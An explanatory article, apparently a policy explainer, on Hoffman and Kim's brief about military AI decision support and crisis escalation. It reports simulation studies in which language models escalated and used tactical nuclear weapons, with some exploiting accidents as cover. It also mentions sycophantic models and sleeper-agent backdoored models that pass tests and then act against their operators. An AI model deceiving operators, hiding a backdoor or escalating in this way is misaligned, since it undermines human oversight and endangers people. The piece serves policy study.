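# Heeu Millie Kim on the risks of pursuing military decision advantage with AI

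## Who is Heeu Millie Kim, and what is military decision advantage?

Heeu Millie Kim is an international affairs researcher who wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In March 2023 she and Wyatt Hoffman published *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a policy brief about armed forces that adopt AI to make better and faster decisions. Hoffman and Kim argued that these forces also take on a new kind of uncertainty, because AI systems sometimes fail unexpectedly, and that such a failure during a crisis could push two states towards war.

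Kim was a semester research analyst on CSET's CyberAI project, according to her CSET profile, *Heeu Millie Kim*. She took a combined bachelor's and master's degree in foreign service at Georgetown, focusing on science, technology and international affairs, with a minor in Mandarin. She grew up in Honolulu and Seoul and hoped for a career in diplomacy, according to Georgetown University's student profile, *Heeu Millie Kim*. Before CSET, she worked at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where she did research on American policy towards East Asia for its Korea Chair.

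Her CSET page lists four publications. She wrote the first, *Indonesia's AI Promise in Perspective* (August 2021), with Kayla Goode, another CSET analyst. *Why Indonesia's Youth Hold the Key to its Tech Sector Progress*, which she and Goode wrote soon afterwards for the Council on Foreign Relations, draws on that report. Her brief with Hoffman and *Examining Singapore's AI Progress*, which she wrote with Goode and Melissa Deng, both came out in March 2023. None of the four is about South Korea, despite her work for the Korea Chair. She wrote all of them with other people, so there is no way to tell which arguments are hers.

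Hoffman's background is in cybersecurity. According to his CSET profile, he worked on cyber strategy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, including the overlap between nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, before joining the CyberAI project. CSET later sponsored him for a fellowship at the US State Department. In 2021 he wrote two CSET briefs alone: *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, on how AI changes the contest between hackers and defenders, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, on why AI systems are hard to secure. The second already contains much of the technical argument of the 2023 brief.

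### Decision advantage

Decision advantage is the ability to understand a situation, decide and act better and faster than an adversary. The idea is older than modern AI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) traces it to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the 1970s described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Boyd had been a fighter pilot, and he was at first describing dogfights, where the pilot who completes the loop sooner can win.

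AI could help at each step. Suppose a fleet commander learns that a large group of foreign warships has left port, and must judge whether they are on exercise or about to attack. Observing means collecting radar tracks, satellite images and radio intercepts, which software can merge into one map within minutes. To orient the commander, an AI model compares the ships' movements with past exercises, detects that fuel tankers have joined them this time, and estimates a 60 percent chance of an attack. A second tool then lists options, such as shadowing the ships, jamming their radar or moving the commander's own fleet, and ranks them by estimated risk. The commander picks one and gives the order. If the other side's staff is still sorting its satellite images then, the commander has decision advantage.

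This kind of software is called a decision support system. It gathers or analyses information, makes forecasts or suggests options, and a human makes the decision. The human's role can reassure people more than it should, because the commander in the example works from the end of a chain of estimates and may never look at the radar tracks. If the model misread the tankers, the ranking of options is based on the same mistake. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover these systems, even though they already shape decisions about whom to kill.

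Hoffman and Kim wrote that strategists in both the United States and China expect better and faster decisions to settle future conflicts. American strategists usually give overload as the reason. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025) says commanders must combine a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, makes the stronger claim that fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now moves faster than people can follow unaided.

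Chinese officers write in much the same terms. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language article *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars*, described an essay by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the army's engineering university. Zhu wanted the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to collect huge amounts of combat data, display the battlefield in real time and use algorithms to draw up the best plans. China may also have a reason of its own. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argued that President Xi Jinping does not fully trust his army's competence and hopes machines will make up for its weaknesses. Xi has removed five of the six members he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, including the last two with substantial operational experience.

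Because decision advantage is relative, a military that doesn't improve loses it when its rival speeds up. Each side therefore has a reason to adopt AI before it is sure the AI works.

### How far the two militaries have gone

The United States uses AI decision support on a large scale. Its main system, the Maven Smart System built by the software company Palantir, combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a plan to extend Maven to thousands of users at five commands. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported a senior official's statement that Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth followed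 the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, Stanley told Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

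These figures come from officials who are promoting the system, and they measure its reach. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that Maven now also handles logistics, readiness and budgeting, so many of the 100,000 users may have nothing to do with targeting. The strike count does not show how many targets the software proposed, how often it was wrong, or how closely anyone checked. Outsiders may find that harder to learn in future. Newsroom America reported that the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging it to share the sort of information that the old office published.

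The public evidence on China mostly shows what its military wants to buy. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarised a review of Chinese military purchasing records by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In an October 2024 notice, the military asked for AI models from the Chinese developer Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system", on which developers could work with two other Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen. In May it asked about running four families of models on an internal network with no internet connection. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. In July, Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers had also used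 models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

It is harder to say what Chinese commanders would do with such tools in a crisis. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and counted those stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than the newspaper's overall coverage of AI. Lim counted keywords and treated the result as the institution's authorised position, which officers may or may not believe. Zhu's essay also called for AI to automate decisions in real time, which is a reason for some doubt.

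The United States is now largely in the situation that Hoffman and Kim wrote about in 2023, and China is clearly trying to get there. The usage figures and procurement notices don't show how the tools behave when two nuclear powers confront each other.

### Three kinds of escalation

Hoffman and Kim worried most about escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. They distinguished three kinds by what decision-makers intended.

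Accidental escalation results from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction. It nearly happened in March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan. India called the launch an accident and nobody was hurt, but *Time to Act* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, describes the fear that Pakistan would fire a missile back.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but misjudges how its adversary will interpret the action. For example, an air force might bomb a radar station to protect its planes, unaware that the enemy also relies on it to warn of a nuclear attack. The enemy could then conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

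Deliberate escalation is a choice. A president who believes that the country's missiles will not survive until morning may decide to fire them tonight.

AI could contribute to each of these. An attack that uses or targets AI could spread beyond its target, and a flawed system could give a leader bad information. A leader who discovers that an adversary has compromised an AI system, making its output untrustworthy, could come to doubt what CSET's *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”* calls "the survivability of critical capabilities".

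### The dilemma

A problem that Hoffman and Kim called the "core dilemma" connects the three. Leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about what is happening on the battlefield, what the adversary intends and is capable of, and whether their own forces could withstand an attack. But adopting AI also creates a new uncertainty, because it may fail and leaders do not know how likely that is or what would follow.

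The fleet commander above must now judge how far to trust the model's 60 percent estimate, as well as whether the ships will attack. There is hardly any track record to go on. The model may have classified hundreds of exercises correctly without ever having been tested on a real invasion, which is the case that matters.

An AI tool can leave a commander better informed even if it makes mistakes, as human analysts do, and Hoffman and Kim were not against using AI. Their argument requires only that AI be wrong in stranger ways than people, even if it is not wrong more often. A leader who has spent decades learning when to doubt a staff officer has not learned when to doubt the software. Chinese military writers have noticed one example. In June 2026, Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported a call in *PLA Daily* for action against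 AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because it makes a commander feel more certain without providing any new information.

### Why better engineering does not remove it

Hoffman and Kim gave two reasons why engineers cannot simply fix this. One is that the systems are probabilistic. They predict from patterns in data, so they always have some chance of giving a wrong answer or behaving unexpectedly, and no test can rule that out. This reason is fairly weak on its own, since no radar or spy satellite is guaranteed to be right either.

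The second is more important. Making AI more robust to unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack tends to reduce its performance elsewhere. Hoffman explained why in 2021 with the example of an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies. If most of the wolves in its training pictures stand in snow, the model learns to associate snow with wolves. This works well until someone adds a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky. A developer can train the model to ignore snow, but it then loses a useful clue and gets worse at telling the two animals apart. A developer can't patch this weakness like an ordinary software bug because it has the same source as the model's skill.

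How much accuracy to give up depends on the threat. Hoffman imagined choosing between two self-driving cars. Under normal conditions, one crashes once every million miles, and the other is harder to fool but crashes once every hundred thousand. The second car has nine more crashes per million miles, so it is the better choice only if attackers would cause more than nine extra crashes over that distance with the first car. A developer can only guess at that number.

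The choice is even harder when the system's job is to predict an adversary. An antivirus program might catch 99 percent of malware but miss any that an attacker has carefully disguised. Training it on disguised samples helps it catch them but may make it worse at detecting ordinary malware. Researchers took apart a commercial antivirus product that relied on machine learning, found strings of characters that the model associated with harmless files, and got malware past it by attaching those strings. Defences had generally held up poorly too. In a February 2020 study, researchers broke all 13 defences they examined.

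Hoffman did not think the situation was hopeless, and described defenders who combine several models with conventional tools so that one catches what another misses. Later work is broadly similar. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris agreed that existing fixes reduce accuracy, but argued that other design choices could deal with the risk without doing so. Pfaff (2026) argued in *From Reliability to Fit* that militaries should worry less about the model's reliability and more about how well people and machines work together. Both papers are compatible with the brief, which claims only that the danger cannot be eliminated.

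It is less clear how far lessons from antivirus software apply to a fleet commander. Hoffman thought cyber defence was unusually hard for AI because attackers can probe a system constantly and learn from one another's attempts, whereas in other kinds of combat engagements come one at a time and weapons change more slowly. These differences should make a military warning system harder to fool. They also mean that its developers see far fewer real attacks and have less chance to find its weaknesses before a crisis.

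## How could an AI failure make a military crisis worse?

A software failure can start a war only if people react to it and the pressures of a crisis make a dangerous reaction look sensible. Hoffman and Kim described three ways this could happen, one for each kind of escalation.

### An attack that spreads

An offensive operation that uses AI or interferes with an adversary's AI could accidentally make a crisis worse. In the brief's executive summary, on CSET's website, Hoffman and Kim warned that such an operation could cause unforeseen failures that cascade. An attacker could steal a model, poison its training data, deceive the sensors that feed it, cut its data links or damage its hardware, according to Kunertova (2026) in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*.

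In an invented example that is not from the brief, one navy feeds false radar signals to the AI model its rival uses to track ships, hoping to hide a convoy for a few hours. It doesn't know that the rival's air defences use the same model, and the false signals also make nonexistent aircraft appear on the air defence screens. The rival's officers could dismiss this as a bug, but an enemy about to attack would also want to confuse their air defences. With only minutes to decide, they launch fighters and arm their missile batteries. The first navy sees the fighters take off but doesn't know why.

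In a report the Atlantic Council produced with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova warned that military AI systems are becoming so complex that armed forces will struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure, so a malfunction can look like an attack. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argued that accidental or inadvertent nuclear use becomes more likely when networks are complex, or when conventional and nuclear forces share them. The rival in the invented case made this kind of mistake by running two defences on one model.

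However, Kunertova also found that AI creates no fundamentally new kind of weakness compared with existing cyber risks, and that escalation will depend on which target is hit, how much damage is done and how many people die. At a workshop in Washington, experts ranked possible responses to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered a nuclear response politically unacceptable. The discussion was calm and everyone knew what had happened, but it still suggests that a failure confined to computers would probably not escalate far unless, as in the invented case, it affected something the other side needed to defend itself.

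### Bad information

A crisis can escalate inadvertently when leaders act on bad information from an AI system. Hoffman and Kim wrote that the system could be insecure, inadequately trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem.

Inadequate training is hard to avoid in a system that warns of nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, pointed out that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. Even after thorough testing, they would not know how it would respond to a harmless event they hadn't thought to simulate.

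A human can catch such an error. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. That system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz worried that a future officer in his position might trust an AI system more than his own judgement. Psychologists call this automation bias. Horowitz cited experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators.

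A wrong answer from a usually reliable tool can do more harm than having no tool. Time pressure adds to this risk because people in a hurry rely on intuition. However, Horowitz noted that an algorithm that detects a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. Whether AI helps depends partly on whether they use the extra minutes to check the warning or to respond faster.

### Language models as crisis advisers

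Language models are easy to apply to the wrong problem because they will answer almost any question, including whether to threaten a nuclear strike. Several research groups have tested what these models choose in simulated crises.

In January 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) published an early and influential test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which cited Hoffman and Kim's brief. They had a language model play the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They ran the game with five models and three starting points: a peaceful world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear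 weapons.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users could control much of this. They ran the peaceful version of the game again with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each change they tested. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and no country used nuclear weapons. Asking it only to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 percent. Nearly eliminating the randomness in its answers cut it by 48 percent.

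They concluded from this that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. The result is useful, but it doesn't quite support that conclusion. They tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, so the calmer model may also have been worse at defending its country. If fewer than 50 words of instructions can halve a model's aggression, its advice depends heavily on instructions that somebody may have written months before the crisis.

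In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models from 2025 play rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games at King's College London. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent, and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

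GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautioned that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about crises that could escalate. Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 percent of its answers to the crisis questions, but chose actual use in less than 2 percent. The two studies' results differ less than they appear to, because the studies counted different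 things. Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, over many turns against an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers.

Their most worrying result is that the models answered inconsistently. They asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and bring their commander opposite recommendations, without any hack or malfunction.

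These experiments measure what a model chooses when it makes the decision, so they don't directly test Hoffman and Kim's concern, which was about people relying on systems that fail or that an adversary has compromised. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar objection to the King's College study, arguing that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Rivera and colleagues also thought that models were more likely to advise people than replace them, but warned that a model could end up making the decisions if busy officials carried out its suggestions with little thought. Testing the effects of such reliance would require human players, some of whom unknowingly received bad advice.

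Payne's games came closest to the brief in simulating accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, as if an order had gone wrong, and informed only the side that had made the move. This happened in 86 percent of the games. The opponent couldn't tell the accident from a deliberate attack, and some models then used their own accident as cover for a real threat. In both games where GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen an already extreme action, which an accident then escalated to the maximum.

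### What an alarm means after tampering

The remaining fault is insecurity. A simple calculation shows how tampering affects a warning system. The numbers are invented and do not come from Hoffman and Kim.

Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an adversary is preparing to attack. A warning system detects 95 percent of real preparations, but it also raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the days when nothing is happening. Over 100,000 days there would be 100 days of real preparations, and the system would detect 95 of them. It would also raise 1,998 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore:

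95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5 percent

Most alarms are false even when the system works as designed, because attacks are so rare. Now suppose that an adversary tampers with the system and the false alarm rate rises to 10 percent. There are then 9,990 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real falls to:

95 / (95 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9 percent

A leader who doesn't know about the tampering will think an attack is almost five times as likely as it is. But one who suspects tampering and can't confirm it won't know which figure applies to the alarm.

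An adversary that was planning to attack would more likely try to stop the system from raising an alarm. If tampering cut the detection rate from 95 to 50 percent, and false alarms stayed at 2 percent, the chance that an attack was under way on a day without an alarm would still be small, but it would rise tenfold, from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

None of these figures would justify a drastic response. But they all assume that the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 to begin with, and a leader who discovers the tampering may no longer believe that.

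### Discovering a compromise

The deliberate route begins when the tampering is discovered. Suppose technicians find it in the middle of a crisis. The leader considers who would do this and why, and decides that the chance of an attack is now 1 in 20. If the damaged system, which has a 10 percent rate of false alarms, then sounds an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 3. The alarm is now more frightening even though the system is less trustworthy.

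If the adversary got into the warning system, the leader must also wonder whether it got into other systems, such as the network that carries launch orders. Hoffman and Kim argued that doubts about whether critical capabilities would work or survive could drive leaders to escalate deliberately if war already looked imminent.

The adversary may have broken into the network only to gather intelligence, as states routinely do. But Hoffman argued in 2021 that the target might see an intrusion as a greater threat, whatever the motive, if it could reveal how to defeat AI-based defences. The target may not be able to tell whether an intruder is spying on such a system or preparing to disable it.

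The idea that a vulnerable command system could tempt a state to strike first is much older than the brief. Schneider, who studies cyber operations and nuclear weapons at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considered North Korea especially likely to be tempted because its nuclear force is small. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons first if its leadership judges a fatal attack on important targets to be "on the horizon".

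There is some evidence against the claim that fear of compromise leads to a first strike. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 people in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers randomly gave some teams a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, told others that their own system was vulnerable, did both for a third group, and did neither for a fourth. They found that the vulnerability created no immediate incentive to strike first.

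Teams that could hack the rival became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Being vulnerable to hacking encouraged teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that an attack on the command system could not prevent a launch. Both measures make an accidental launch more likely.

The game tested fear of hacking in general, with no AI involved, and its two states were equally strong, so it is weak evidence about a country in North Korea's position. Players also don't feel the fear of a real crisis, which could make leaders either more reckless or more careful. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest version of Hoffman and Kim's third route, in which discovering a compromise leads directly to a first strike. It fits better with a slower version, in which frightened leaders loosen control over their own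 weapons and a later mistake causes the damage. Schneider later argued, in 2026, that the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that exploit trust in data to disrupt decisions.

### Could the risks make leaders more cautious?

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, doubted that uncertainty about AI must be destabilising. States that know AI is risky may be more careful about where they use it. Militaries want their systems to work, and leaders want to keep control of their nuclear weapons. He asked why a military that tests its equipment strictly would hand early warning to an algorithm it couldn't properly test.

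Horowitz expected trust in AI to go through three stages. At first people trust it too much, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. Then, after some disappointments, they trust it too little. Eventually they learn from experience how much trust its performance justifies. Too little trust can also do harm, because a commander may ignore an accurate system that would have exposed a false alarm. But Horowitz thought slight distrust of a good missile-warning system could be useful, since it would keep its operators alert.

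In Horowitz's view, how much risk a state will take depends above all on its second-strike capability, its ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could hit back can wait and has little reason to automate, while one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to take chances with AI. He suggested that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be in the latter position, but said there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this.

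If a country has missile submarines at sea that its rival can't find, its president can learn that someone has hacked the warning system and still wait, because the submarines would survive an attack and could strike back. Horowitz doubted that AI would soon make such submarines easy to find, because tracking anything underwater is so hard. A deliberate nuclear first strike prompted by a hacked AI system therefore seems very unlikely, at least for the United States.

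Some answers follow from Hoffman and Kim's reasoning. Horowitz was mostly explaining why a state would be careful about adopting AI for nuclear weapons. The deliberate route starts after the state has come to rely on a system, and its leaders may discover that the system is compromised when they have no time to replace it. They may also be cautious only about nuclear weapons. Maven spread rapidly through the US armed forces in 2026, which does not look cautious. The "critical capabilities" need not be nuclear, either. A leader who thinks an adversary has compromised the network guiding the country's conventional missiles may fire those first. Horowitz acknowledged that where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, even a purely conventional war could put the nuclear forces at risk.

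According to Horowitz, the states with the least secure nuclear forces are the most tempted to rely on AI. Waiting would also be most dangerous for these states if they found out that someone had tampered with the AI.

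## What safeguards did Hoffman and Kim propose, and have they been adopted?

Because no military can guarantee that AI will behave as intended, Hoffman and Kim wanted to make failures rarer and limit the harm from those that still happen. The executive summary on CSET's website lists six recommendations, three on how a military builds and uses its own AI and three on how the United States could reassure other countries, especially China. The US government already supported much of this when the brief came out, but since 2025 it has dropped most of its international efforts and pushed for faster adoption of AI at home.

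### Requirements for each mission

Hoffman and Kim wanted militaries to define what an AI system must be able to do before anyone relies on it for a particular mission. Their examples were confidence metrics and safeguards that detect compromise or emergent properties (behaviour nobody designed). These requirements mainly guard against inadvertent escalation, in which leaders act on bad information.

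The 60 percent chance of attack in the fleet commander's example is a confidence metric. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that attacks follow about 60 percent of the time when the model estimates 60 percent. A developer can check the calibration of a model that recognises fuel tankers in satellite images by counting the tankers in a thousand images that the model rated at 60 percent. Nobody can do the same for invasions because there have been too few.

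High confidence also doesn't rule out tampering, since a model that receives false radar signals can be both confident and wrong. Technicians could run the same test images through the model every day and look for changed answers, or compare its output with a sensor on a separate network. The daily test could miss the "sleeper agents" that Rosen and Anderson-Samways warned of, which are models that an adversary has altered to behave normally in tests but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. The sensor comparison has a better chance of catching these because it checks the model's answers during real operations.

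Detection also has a risk that follows from Hoffman and Kim's argument. If discovering a compromise can drive a leader to escalate deliberately, a detector that goes off during a crisis could make the crisis worse. Missing the compromise is no safer, because the leader would then believe the compromised system's false alarms. The best answer is probably to run the checks constantly in peacetime, when technicians have weeks to find out how far an intruder got, and to keep a backup that shares no software with the main system.

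### Limits on what AI is used for

The second recommendation was to give AI narrow questions that suit it and leave others, such as what an adversary intends, to human judgement. Militaries should also consider keeping AI out of some areas altogether. These limits would prevent one cause of bad information, which is using AI on the wrong kind of problem. In the fleet example, software would count the ships and identify the tankers, and an officer would judge whether an attack was coming.

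The boundary between narrow findings and judgements about intent is hard to maintain in practice. A report that tankers have joined a fleet is a narrow finding, but adding that the fleet resembles none of its last 40 exercises comes close to judging intent. Language models make this even harder because an officer can ask one what the enemy wants.

People also may not read intentions better than machines do, and many wars have begun with a human misjudgement. But human analysts can draw on information that is hard to put into training data, such as a rival leader's domestic troubles or a diplomat's private remarks. That is a reason to keep a person responsible for the judgement, but software can still contribute evidence.

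### Preparing the people in charge

Hoffman and Kim also wanted senior decision-makers to help develop, test and evaluate the systems they will rely on, and to learn AI's strengths and flaws well enough to recognise a failure. This would mostly help contain failures that the other measures did not prevent.

Hoffman and Kim's proposal depends on human review, which may not work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warned that people who keep deferring to the software may also lose the skill to do the analysis themselves.

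How well review works depends on the time available. If a careful review took 20 minutes, reviewing the 340 or so targets that US forces struck each day in the Iran campaign would take about 113 hours of work, or 14 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing each target at five stages would take about 70 people. The 20 minutes is a guess, and the software may have proposed many more targets than US forces struck, but a large military could provide enough reviewers. Adding staff would not give a president more time to respond to a warning of incoming missiles.

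The best reply is that leaders can do much of the thinking in advance. A president who has watched a warning system fail in an exercise may remember to ask whether a second sensor confirms the warning. But senior officials may not make the time, and a one-hour briefing would technically meet the recommendation while teaching them very little.

### What CSET added in 2025

Hoffman and Kim focused on political and military leaders in a crisis. CSET's April 2025 report on military decision-making is meant for commanders running operations, who coordinate units, organise supplies and choose artillery targets. Its advice covers scope, data and the interaction between people and machines.

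In discussing scope, Hoffman and Kim distinguished predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. The physics of where a shell will land is well understood, but nobody has an accurate model of what an enemy general will do next. According to the full CSET report, few models of combat that go beyond physics have been adequately validated, although such models can still help commanders organise a decision and question their assumptions. Hoffman and Kim also collected official statements about AI, including a Russian one that predicted the technology would remove uncertainty from assessing a situation. They thought this impossible because some uncertainty about what an enemy will do always remains.

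Hoffman and Kim point out that data about war is scarce and that sensor placement and enemy deception skew what exists, so more training may not help. Traditional intelligence work can be more valuable in such cases because analysts understand the context.

The section on people and machines covers language models, which spread after Hoffman and Kim finished their brief. These models can confidently state false information and invent a justification for it, which makes users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. Organisations can also come to rely on a tool because it is easy to use, and then rush decisions.

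CSET's five recommendations are more concrete than those in the 2023 brief:

- Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which their staff may use a system.
- Operators should receive training, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam.
- Units should renew their certification regularly.
- Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI safety, like the officers who already handle accident prevention.
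- That officer should record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

The last safeguard would gradually provide some of the track record that the fleet commander lacks. All five concern a military's own conduct, so they do not reassure an adversary.

### Reassuring other states

Hoffman and Kim's other three recommendations were about assurance, which means giving other states reason to believe that a military designs and uses its AI safely. They wanted the United States to take these steps and, as far as possible, encourage China to take similar ones.

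One proposal was to clarify the practices and safeguards that limit the risks of decision support. This could prevent a rival from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, or from assuming that a machine is about to launch missiles. A military can publish its procedures but keep technical details secret, which avoids most of the risk that an enemy will use the information to get around a safeguard. For instance, it could announce that two independent sensors must confirm any missile warning before the president receives it, without identifying the sensors. However, a rival may not believe the announcement, and the details that would convince it often have to stay secret.

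Hoffman and Kim also proposed working with other countries on technical safeguards and best practices that benefit everyone. Helping China's military software work better could make Americans safer, because they too are in danger if a Chinese warning system mistakes an exercise for an attack. But a tool that protects Chinese systems from tampering would also protect them from American hackers, which gives the US military some reason to object. Testing methods are probably the easiest place to start, because sharing them reveals little about any particular system.

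The last safeguard was restraint in offensive operations that use AI or target an adversary's AI, where the risk of escalation is significant. Restraint addresses accidental escalation because there would be fewer attacks that could spread, and deliberate escalation because states would discover fewer compromised systems. It is also the hardest safeguard to verify, because a government that promised not to hack a warning system could still do so in secret.

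Restraint can still be worthwhile without verification. If the United States required the president's approval for any operation against a nuclear rival's warning system, it would be less likely to cause a disaster, whatever the rival did. The nuclear wargame supports this, since the teams that could hack their rival were overconfident. The rule would do less to reassure the rival, which would have to trust that the United States was following it.

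### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023, two months before the brief. The update set requirements to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. Hoffman and Kim wanted almost the same requirements for software that informs decisions.

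Rosen and Anderson-Samways attributed the directive's gap on decision support to an assumption that such tools leave human judgement intact because they do not fire weapons. They wanted the Pentagon to extend the directive, make a named person accountable for each attack that uses AI to choose targets, and require careful human review of every target the AI generates.

Their criticism probably still holds. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, Tan was still calling for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. Tan was discussing the meaning of "autonomous weapons", so this is only indirect evidence about decision support, and the Pentagon could have changed the directive since.

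Decision support was already covered by the five ethical principles, including reliability and traceability, that the Pentagon adopted for all its AI in 2020. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also mentioned a team, set up under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could become the closest equivalent to Hoffman and Kim's mission requirements, depending on what the team decides to test.

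The Pentagon's leaders have had other priorities. Their AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits constraints to "any lawful use", according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. A legal standard helps protect civilians, but it gives commanders no guidance on how far to trust a forecast. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) noted in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* that the Pentagon's "AI-first" approach covers decision support from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump had directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

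### The Political Declaration

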